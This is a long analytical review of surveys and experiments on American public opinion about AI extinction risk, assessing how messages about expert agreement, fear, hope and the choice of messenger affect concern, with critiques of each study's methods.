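In April, only 4% of Americans picked AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction, according to Rethink Priorities. Nuclear war got 42%, and climate change, asteroids and pandemics also came ahead of AI. Respondents could choose only one cause, so the 4% excludes anyone who ranked AI second. But 72% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. More people expected AI to do good than harm, by 48% to 31%.

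YouGov had reported greater alarm earlier that month, with 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss thought this question mixed several things, because people might say they were concerned if they thought extinction was likely, if they thought it would be terrible, or if they actually worried about it. So they asked about worry and likelihood separately. They estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

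Elsey and Moss also measured second-order beliefs by asking respondents what share of the population held the ten-year view. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, both above the 9% who reported holding it. They suggested that some respondents might have hidden their own fear, or that people might overestimate other people's. Either way, there was no sign that worried Americans underestimated how many others shared their worry. Hendrycks may have been right about pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers, but the general public did not show it on this question.

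When respondents read the Center's May statement in June, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed, but 68% worried at most a little in daily life. Elsey and Moss calculated that a randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50% would mean no difference. Hinton's departure and the statement had both made headlines in between, so the famous names did not cause an immediate surge of worry. The statement was only three days old, though, which makes this weak evidence about its eventual influence.

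In one survey, half of Americans put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 15% or more. The average was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points to another survey with a median of 1%. That survey offered six fixed options, of which 1% was the third lowest. AI Impacts argued that people's real estimates must be far below 15%, because they rate several other dangers as bigger. I would add that many respondents probably had no number in mind until someone asked, so the form of the question could easily have influenced their answers.

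### Why people disagreed

Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 new Prolific members whether they agreed with the May statement and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) groups by theme the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could count under several themes, and the figures are not weighted to match the population.

The most common theme, in 36% of comments, was that other problems mattered more. Many of these people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and others brought up climate change. Another 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. One person in this last group couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that we were still here 39 years later. Claims that people would keep AI under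 control appeared in 8.8% of comments, and so did mentions of AI's benefits. Only 2.9% dismissed the worry as science fiction, which was perhaps the reaction advocates had feared most.

The organizers' claim was less minimal than it looked, because ranking AI with nuclear war gave moderately concerned people a reason to disagree. Some respondents who rejected the statement still wanted AI carefully monitored, and one thought governments using AI against their own people were a greater danger than rogue machines. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people cited other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people. Moss and Sleegers caution that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones when asked.

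A reader of their report suspected that the real reason was often social, because people ask whether anyone like them is worried, and the best-known messengers were "nerdy white men". Moss replied that an experiment could easily test this, but that it didn't fit well with the surveys, in which women supported a pause and regulation more than men did.

### Polls with a sponsor

In August 2023 the AI Policy Institute introduced itself with a survey of 1,001 voters, which YouGov had carried out on 18–21 July. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, its founders said that AI lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that theirs would fill that role. They also hoped to convince politicians that slowing AI was popular, so their polls were meant to provide social proof as well as measure opinion.

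Voters polled by the Institute agreed with the May sentence by 70% to 11%. An earlier YouGov poll of 2,000 people, in early June, found that 55% agreed and 18% disagreed, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024). Some of the gap between pollsters comes from how many respondents stayed neutral or unsure. Among those who took a side, about 69% agreed in Rethink Priorities' poll, 75% in YouGov's and 86% in the Institute's, so something else must have differed too. The Institute polled voters rather than all adults, and it asked many other questions about AI's dangers, which may have made respondents more worried if they came first. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% agreed.

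The press release made voters' answers sound stronger than they were. According to the release, 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe (83% in its opening paragraph). In AI Impacts' list, 28% called this extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% only somewhat likely. The release also reported that 76% believed AI could threaten humanity's existence. Those voters had said only that they were concerned about this, and 33 of the 76 percentage points came from voters who were "somewhat" concerned.

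Another headline was that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. AI Impacts lists two separate questions here, one with answers of 72% and 12% and the other with 82% and 8%, so the Institute seems to have combined the 72% from the first with the 8% from the second. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported the combined figures.

In September, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,118 voters whether to focus on "powerful unknown threats" or "weaker known near term threats"; 46% chose the powerful threats and 22% the weaker ones (*Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*). The wording seems to favor the first answer, since people have little reason to prioritize a threat described as weaker. The questionnaire for a later poll, the Institute's *AIPI Survey*, has a longer version with arguments for both sides, but it still ends by asking people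 to choose between "weaker but known" and "more dangerous but unknown" threats, and 53% chose the second.

Vox reported that 63% of voters in the September poll wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The Institute also worded the argument that America must stay ahead of China in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time. This is good practice because it shows that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. But Vox acknowledged that opinions about a technology that doesn't exist yet are hard to interpret.

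A poll sponsored by an advocacy group can still be informative. In July the AI Policy Institute found 49% of voters in favour of a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% against, almost the same as Rethink Priorities had found in April for the pause proposed in the March letter (51% and 25%). By June 2026, most of the Institute's policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, according to its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). A sponsor's influence is easier to see in its choice of questions and headline figures. The Institute also conceded in its launch release that AI was less salient than other political issues, and AI Impacts found that under 1% of people considered AI the most important issue.

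The pause polls also offer a hint about social proof. In early April, YouGov found 69% in favour and 13% against after showing people a message supporting a pause. In a follow-up, support ranged from 58% to 61%, and one version of the question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities changed this to "some" leaders and added that others disagreed, in the hope of reducing demand effects, where respondents adjust their answers to what they guess the researcher wants. It found 51% support. The number of signatories may have been persuasive, but YouGov got 60% with a version that also mentioned opposition, and the two pollsters used different samples. Testing the effect of the wording would require randomly assigning the versions to respondents within one survey.

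### Would it help to say that experts agree?

Climate researchers have studied this kind of message for years. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, in which a person's estimate of scientific agreement influences her other beliefs. According to the model, learning that nearly all climate scientists agree raises her estimate of their agreement. The higher estimate makes her more certain that climate change is real and caused by people, and more worried about it, which makes her more willing to support action.

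About 1,100 Americans took part in their experiment. They estimated what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening. Most of them then read that the figure was 97%, and afterwards estimated again. The message raised estimates by about 13 percentage points. To work out the effect on a later belief, the researchers multiplied two numbers,

indirect effect = a × b,

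where a is the change in estimated agreement and b is how much the later belief rises with each point of estimated agreement. If b were 0.2, for instance, a 13-point change would raise the later belief by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale.

The first number comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation. People who already worry about the climate may guess that more scientists agree because of that worry. Dan Kahan, who studies how people's values affect their views of science, reanalysed the data in 2017. He found no significant difference between the people who read the message and the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that they had predicted the message would work by changing people's estimates of scientific agreement, and that an experiment of this size could easily miss the small total effect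 on beliefs and support. In 2019 they reported a replication with more than 6,000 people, in which those beliefs did shift slightly.

Later evidence suggests that each side was partly right. In an experiment with about 10,500 participants in 27 countries, published in 2024, the 97% message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It moved their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10, and had no direct effect on support for public action. By the measure Elsey and Moss used for worry, a shift of 0.10 means someone who read the message has about a 53% chance of holding a stronger belief than someone who didn't. A meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines also found a sizeable effect on estimated agreement and a small one on belief. An effect this small won't transform public opinion, but it can still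 matter if the message costs little to send and reaches millions of people.

A more basic difficulty for AI is that nobody can truthfully put a figure like 97% in the message. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. A mean three times the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers while most gave low ones.

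Some AI researchers dispute these figures. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they complained that the questions leaned towards alarm and that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist funders. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that people want to know what AI researchers think.

Accurately reporting researchers' estimates might even reduce concern. The median American in June 2023 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15%, while the median researcher gave 5% for a broader outcome with no deadline. Deferring to the typical researcher would make someone who gave 15% less worried and someone who gave 1% more worried. The choice of statistic also matters. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. "Half of experts say 5% or less" and "more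 than a third of experts say 10% or more" both describe the same survey accurately, but they would probably push listeners in opposite directions.

Campaigners had already tried the more alarming kind of message. In a talk in spring 2023, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from our inability to control AI. They compared this to boarding a plane that half its engineers thought might crash. The figure came from an AI Impacts survey question that only 162 researchers had answered. The plane comparison is an argument for taking precautions because experts cannot rule out disaster. Unlike the climate message, it does not require a consensus that disaster is coming.

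Researchers agree more about what to do than about how likely a catastrophe is. About 70% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI safety research should have higher priority than it did, and the May statement was also about priorities. A message based on that agreement would be accurate, but people would learn little from it about the odds of a catastrophe.

Nobody seems to have published a full gateway test on AI, which would tell a random half of participants how many AI researchers are worried, then track participants' estimates of expert agreement and their own beliefs. Until somebody does, the climate results are the best guide. I expect the effect to be smaller for AI, because the climate message works by correcting people who greatly underestimate how many climate scientists agree, and AI researchers are not nearly as united.

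### Objections to the warnings

The sharpest early criticism of the March letter came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose well-known paper on the dangers of large language models was cited in support in the letter's first footnote. At the end of March they objected that the signatories were frightening people with imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies exploited workers, took data without permission and concentrated power in a few hands. They also argued that the talk of superhuman AI was good advertising for the companies.

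Others suspected that the companies wanted regulation that would burden their competitors. Altman had suggested licences for powerful AI systems to the US Senate two weeks before he signed the May statement. That October, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction so that lawmakers would restrict open-source rivals. Hinton replied that his own case didn't fit the theory, because he had left Google to speak about the threat.

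The charge of self-interest fits some signatories much better than others. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month that he called for a pause, which would have given xAI time to catch up with its competitors. The chief executives who signed in May gave up nothing by signing. Neither point applies to Hinton, or to professors such as Bengio and Russell, who had no leading product to promote. Even without the executives, the list of signatories included many researchers, though readers had to know who was who to tell them apart. A signatory with a selfish motive may still be right about the danger.

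In a June 2023 Ipsos poll listed by AI Impacts, 83% of American respondents did not trust the groups and companies developing AI to do so responsibly. The executives who made the May statement newsworthy by signing it may therefore have impressed journalists and politicians more than the public, or convinced people that the companies needed watching without convincing them that AI posed a risk of extinction.

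On present harms, Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore either current or future ones. This answers the charge that worrying about extinction is inconsistent with caring about exploited workers, but not the charge that talk of extinction was using up the limited attention of newspapers and legislators. Researchers soon began to test that second, empirical claim.

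## 2023 to spring 2026: experiments on what persuades people

In 2023 there was hardly any evidence on whether talk of extinction changes people's minds, though critics who feared it would crowd out other harms assumed that it does. When a forum user called Yanni asked who was testing messages about AI safety on the public, one person who replied could name only one study, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization that tries to make people aware of such dangers.

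### Before and after a warning

For that study, Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults in December 2022 through Prolific, the paid survey website that Rethink Priorities also used. Participants listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. Then they read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI and answered the same questions again. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper summary* reports that the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Across the articles and videos, an average of 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it, with a range of 26% to 64%.

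Everyone in the study saw a warning, so there was no comparison group. People who have just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for when they get the same question again. Even if they don't care about pleasing anyone, AI will be the first danger that comes to mind. A control group who watched something unrelated would at least have shown how much answers change when people answer twice.

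Georgiadis also counted any rise in a person's estimate as increased awareness and treated a fall the same as no change. If 30% of people changed their estimates at random, half of them upwards, 15% would seem to have become more aware even though the average hadn't changed. The rise in the average isn't inflated in this way.

Nobody checked how long the effect lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory has cited research in which newspaper opinion pieces changed the minds of 15% to 20% of readers and about half of those changes lasted, but that research was not about AI.

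In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, again without a control group. AI moved up the lists of about half the people who saw items from The Economist, CNN or CNBC, or an essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky. It moved up the lists of about 30% of those who saw two Fox News items. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the first four outlets, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets may be more persuasive.

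But the items also differed in content. The Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, while Yudkowsky's essay called for AI development to be shut down. Time, a trusted outlet, published both the item with the largest effect on estimates of the chance of extinction and one of those with the smallest. Yudkowsky's essay raised the average estimate by 11 points, while an article by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, raised it by about 4. With only 50 people per item, chance could also easily produce an 18-point gap between two items.

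The lists that people made before seeing any warning avoid demand effects. AI appeared on 7% of them in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* adds 15% for April 2024 and 24% for a later survey. It acknowledges that the method is rough, because some respondents contradicted themselves or didn't take the questions seriously. The Observatory suggested that news coverage after ChatGPT's release explained the first rise, but these surveys can't separate the influence of the news from that of friends or of using the technology.

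### News about AI and news about science

Random assignment solves some of these problems. If chance decides who reads what, the groups should be alike on average beforehand, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the reading. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) used this method with 1,491 members of an American panel. The panel recruits by random sampling, so it represents the country better than a website whose members sign themselves up.

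In March and April 2024, half of the participants read three short news excerpts about AI, covering the language abilities of GPT models, an algorithm for detecting cervical cancer, and romantic chatbots. The other half read about non-AI research on similar subjects: how babies learn language, a possible treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each excerpt, participants rated how much they trusted the advance from 1 to 5.

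People trusted the AI advance less in all three cases, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the science news would be more trusting than a random reader of the AI news about 81% of the time for dating, but only 56% for medicine.

The main weakness is that the paired excerpts differed in more than the presence of AI. For example, a chatbot girlfriend is a product many people find distasteful, whereas brain chemistry is a fact about nature. There was also no group that read nothing, so the result doesn't show whether the AI news lowered trust or the science news raised it.

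Nikolova and Angrisani also didn't ask about catastrophe, and someone can distrust a dating chatbot without expecting AI to cause one. They did ask whether each excerpt made people afraid. In their analysis, fear accounted for about a sixth of the trust gap for language and very little of the gap for medicine. These shares are only suggestive, because the experiment randomized what people read but not how afraid they felt. It provides better evidence that Americans were already wary of AI than that any warning had made them wary.

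### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 Prolific members: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out favorable results.

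Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and short introductions about AI catastrophes, five about present harms such as bias, five about AI's benefits, or nothing at all. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in content rather than tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how people who read about catastrophe differed from people who read nothing, in points on the scale given.

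| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–10) | | | +0.31 (p = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
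| Impact of present harms (1–10) | | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so we would expect three or four p-values to fall below 0.05 by chance even if all the hypotheses were wrong. The p-values in the table are therefore adjusted upwards for the number of tests.

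The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step on the five-point scale. Ratings for present harms rose in February, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Most of the later differences were also upwards, but too small to distinguish from chance.

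The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened. After adjustment, the fall just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and a critic could reasonably have taken it seriously. But it did not recur in June, when the experiment was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. June's margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. A simple average of the two months is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

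The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* led with the finding that even people who had just read headlines about catastrophe thought AI was more likely to cause present harms. This finding is about people's existing priorities rather than the effect of the headlines. Participants also rated the impact of a catastrophe, if one occurred, about the same as the impact of present harms. Taken literally, these ratings make human extinction about as bad as misinformation, so many participants were probably expressing general unease rather than comparing outcomes.

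The evidence that the headlines increased concern about catastrophe also depends on the capability question, which asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realized after February that this wording might mix likelihood with impact. They recorded answers only once, straight after the reading, so the effect may have faded within days.

A more serious limitation is that participants could give every danger a 10, whereas newspapers and legislators have limited space and time and must choose between subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing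 AI can make documented harms less visible. There is now fairly strong evidence against critics' claim that warnings make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs, but the claim that warnings divert money and political attention has not been tested.

### Frightening and hopeful articles

Several advocates have also tried to find out which kind of warning works best. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a master's project at the University of Oxford with 1,200 Americans. They were randomly assigned to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One article covered only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

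The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for federal regulation. The hopeful one had a slightly larger effect, apparently because its readers found it more credible and thought regulation more likely to work, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance.

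The most frightening message isn't necessarily the best for every purpose, because an audience may need to believe that something can be done before it will support doing it. However, Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and Barten pointed out that with only one article per emotion, something other than the emotion could explain an article's effect.

Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* offers much weaker evidence. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people one of four short texts, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure includes the 27% of participants who were only "slightly" more concerned. Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey, including the reading.

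The study had no control group, and 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, whom he thanks for listening to months of talk about AI risk. He asked participants whether the reading had changed their level of concern, rather than measuring it before and after. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned" and one was "less concerned", so a polite person who felt little effect might well choose "slightly more". The result shows that people are willing to say a text affected them, which is much easier to achieve than changing their minds.

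One of Wilson's texts consisted mainly of experts' worries and named famous people who had signed the March 2023 letter. It scored 1.52 on a scale where 1 means "slightly more concerned" and 2 means "moderately more concerned". A story about gradually losing control of AI scored 1.88, and the other two texts scored 1.36 and 1.24. With 25 people per text, these differences could easily be due to chance.

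### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, before the audience joined in. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 answered both polls and could be matched.

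Before the event, these 89 people gave a median chance of 50% that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Afterwards the median was 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from broad bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median jumped when the middle answer moved from one band to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same band both times. The rise from 93% to 96% amounts to two or three people.

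Self-selection explains much of the high level of concern. The audience had chosen to attend a talk warning that everyone might die. Before it began, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and they were more than twice as likely to endorse the global priority as the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The figures of 70% and 96% can't be used as estimates of what the public, or even Harvard, would think after hearing the arguments. Selection may also have continued during the evening, because 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who found Soares unconvincing may have been more likely to leave early or ignore the second.

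Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This is consistent with Deutsch and Gerard's proposal that people who are unsure of their own judgment are easier to influence. The results don't show whether those who changed their estimates were responding to the arguments, to Soares's confidence, or to a hall full of worried people.

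Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, even anonymously. Demand effects like this may be a smaller problem in ordinary survey experiments. In 2019, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found that telling respondents what the researchers expected hardly changed the results of several such experiments. Their finding is somewhat reassuring about the Zurich study, but less so about the talk, where people answered the same questions twice, an hour apart, with the speaker still in the room.

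A control group would have helped here too. If more people had wanted seats than the hall could hold, the organizers could have assigned seats by lottery and sent the same questions that evening to the people who missed out. The two groups would have been equally interested in the subject, so the difference between their answers would have measured the effect of attending.

### Whether extinction messages fail

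Some people who want AI regulated think talking about extinction is a bad tactic. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and for two partner organizations, and they accept that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons to expect the message to fail. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios in which AI improves very fast feel unreal. And they pay most attention to things they can connect with their own lives, which is hard with a takeover by machines. The researchers add that concern about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60% in various polls despite years of publicity. Few people searched the web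 for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" also rose.

They propose campaigning on jobs and children instead. They argue that rules passed for these reasons, including safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, could later help prevent a catastrophe. They concede that this might not happen, and that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

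A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages but can't show that any of them fails. In its simplest form, a message's score is

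(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

Respondents picked a worst message each time they picked a best one, so if all the messages appeared equally often, their scores must add up to zero. Some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. For example, if the jobs messages would persuade 10 extra people in every 100 to sign a petition and the extinction messages 8, respondents might still rank extinction last. The study did not include a group that saw no message, or give anyone the chance to sign anything.

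The Zurich experiments did have such a group, and their headlines about catastrophe increased concern about it. That finding and the result of Johanna's frightening article are both hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply dismiss reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to AI. The web searches don't settle the matter either, because the comparison is between warnings about a possible future and news of an actual death. A reported death caused by losing control of an AI system might have produced a similar jump.

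However, the Zurich results support part of their case. People already thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, so a campaign about those harms requires less persuasion. Hoes and Gilardi's published estimates are also about beliefs, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues care about action. A headline can convince someone that AI might kill everyone without making her write to her senator. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest that worry about jobs doesn't readily lead to political action either, because people worried about their work rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The evidence supports starting with familiar harms to recruit people quickly, but not the stronger claim that warnings of extinction don't work.

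### Do "people like me" matter?

Most of these experiments varied the message. The reader who complained in 2023 about "nerdy white men" had raised the separate question of whether the messenger matters. Moss replied that women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI, although most of the messengers were men.

That reply is inconclusive because women may have been more worried to begin with. In 1994 the psychologist Paul Slovic and two colleagues reported that white American men rated a wide range of health and environmental risks lower than other Americans did. In Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment, the gap in trust between AI and other science was wider among women than men in all three subject areas, even though participants read ordinary news rather than a campaigner's warning.

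To learn whether the messenger's gender affects women's support for a pause, a researcher has to compare women who heard the case from a woman with women who heard it from a man. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men support a pause after hearing the case from men, but 70% of women would support it if they heard the same case from women. A poll taken while men do most of the talking would find support ten points higher among women than men, as Moss would expect, but it would not show that women's support would be another ten points higher if they had heard the case from women.

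The Observatory's first study comes slightly closer, because it measured change. Women's estimates of the risk rose by 4.3 points more than men's, although the famous people named in the items were all men (Hawking, Musk and the YouTube star PewDiePie). So male messengers don't seem to have put women off altogether, but a female messenger might have moved them further. Sex is also only one kind of likeness, and a churchgoer or a truck driver may care more about a speaker's faith or job.

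Famous speakers raise the same difficulty. In the comments on Otto Barten's forum post about that study, one reader credited the success of a CNN clip to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that a CNBC article about Hawking's warnings had unremarkable effects, and thought the clip might have succeeded because James Barrat, who appears in it, speaks smoothly. The results are consistent with both explanations, because the clip and the article differed in speaker, wording and format.

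No published experiment on AI risk seems to have changed only a message's speaker, or only the share of people said to agree with it. Trippenbach and colleagues come nearest to testing social proof, and found that plain statements of risk beat appeals to consensus for jobs and children. But people are bad at noticing how others influence them. In a 2008 study of Californian households, Jessica Nolan, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that people saved the most energy after reading that their neighbours were saving it, though they rated this message among the least motivating. Respondents choosing the most compelling of four messages may likewise pass over the one that would have changed their behaviour.

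### What a clean test would look like

A researcher could record a computer scientist, a nurse, a pastor and an employee of an AI company reading the same short warning about AI risk. The researcher would randomly assign participants to see one of the recordings, the text with no speaker, or an unrelated text. Each type of speaker would need several people to play it, because otherwise an apparent effect of the speaker's job might only reflect one person's traits, such as a pleasant voice.

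To test whether likeness matters, the researcher has to look at how the effect of the speaker differs between audiences. Let W(f) be the average concern of women who heard a female speaker, W(m) that of women who heard a male one, and M(f) and M(m) the same for men. The effect of likeness is then

[W(f) − W(m)] − [M(f) − M(m)].

If women are simply more worried than men, that adds the same amount to W(f) and W(m) and cancels out, which removes the flaw in Moss's reply. If female speakers are more persuasive to everyone, that cancels out too.

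Researchers can vary the share of people said to agree in the same way, by adding one sentence to the text. They wouldn't need to lie, because polls on the May 2023 statement found both 55% and 70% agreement. One group could read the lower figure, another the higher one, and a third no figure. Researchers could then ask participants how many Americans they think agree, to check whether the sentence changed their second-order beliefs. If it didn't, a failure to change participants' own views would be only weak evidence against social proof.

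An experiment on vaccination shows that this can work outside AI. In 2021, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told a randomly chosen part of a Czech sample that about 90% of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. Most people thought only about half did. Vaccination was about four percentage points higher in the group that was told, and the difference persisted for months. But the doctors were experts as well as numerous, so the result combines social proof with trust in a profession.

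A further step would be to separate the effects of information and social pressure. Half of the participants could answer in private, and half after learning that other participants would see their names and answers. If the higher figure increased concern equally in both groups, people were probably treating it as evidence. If it increased concern only when others would see the answers, people were more likely trying to fit in. Asking participants again a month later would show whether the change lasted, and offering them a real petition to sign would show whether it affected what they did.

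Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% cut-off, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. For d = 0.1, roughly the size of the larger effects on belief in the climate consensus experiments, that is about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in all. Detecting a likeness effect of the same size takes about four times as many people in total, some 12,500, because the calculation combines the sampling errors of four averages instead of two. That is slightly more than all three Zurich experiments put together. Wilson's groups of 25 could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, eight times as large.

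## 2025 to July 2026: campaigns recruit messengers from outside the AI field

In 2025, campaigners had no clean comparison of messengers, so they chose them largely by judgment. Trust surveys helped only a little, because pollsters usually ask whom people trust to build or regulate AI rather than whose warnings they believe.

### Whom people trust

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Still, 58% were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

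The public relations firm Edelman came closer to asking about messengers in November 2023, when it asked people in 28 countries whom they trusted to tell the truth about new innovations and technologies. Scientists and "someone like me" each got 74%. The question wasn't specific to AI, though, and respondents may have taken "someone like me" to mean a person who shares their opinions.

Clergy get lower ratings in general surveys. In December 2024, 30% of Americans told Gallup that clergy had high or very high ethical standards, compared with 76% for nurses and 8% for members of Congress. But a pastor speaks mostly to people who chose that church, so a national average is weak evidence of how a congregation would respond to a sermon on AI.

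The figures favour scientists and ordinary people over executives and politicians, but none of them shows whom people would believe about extinction.

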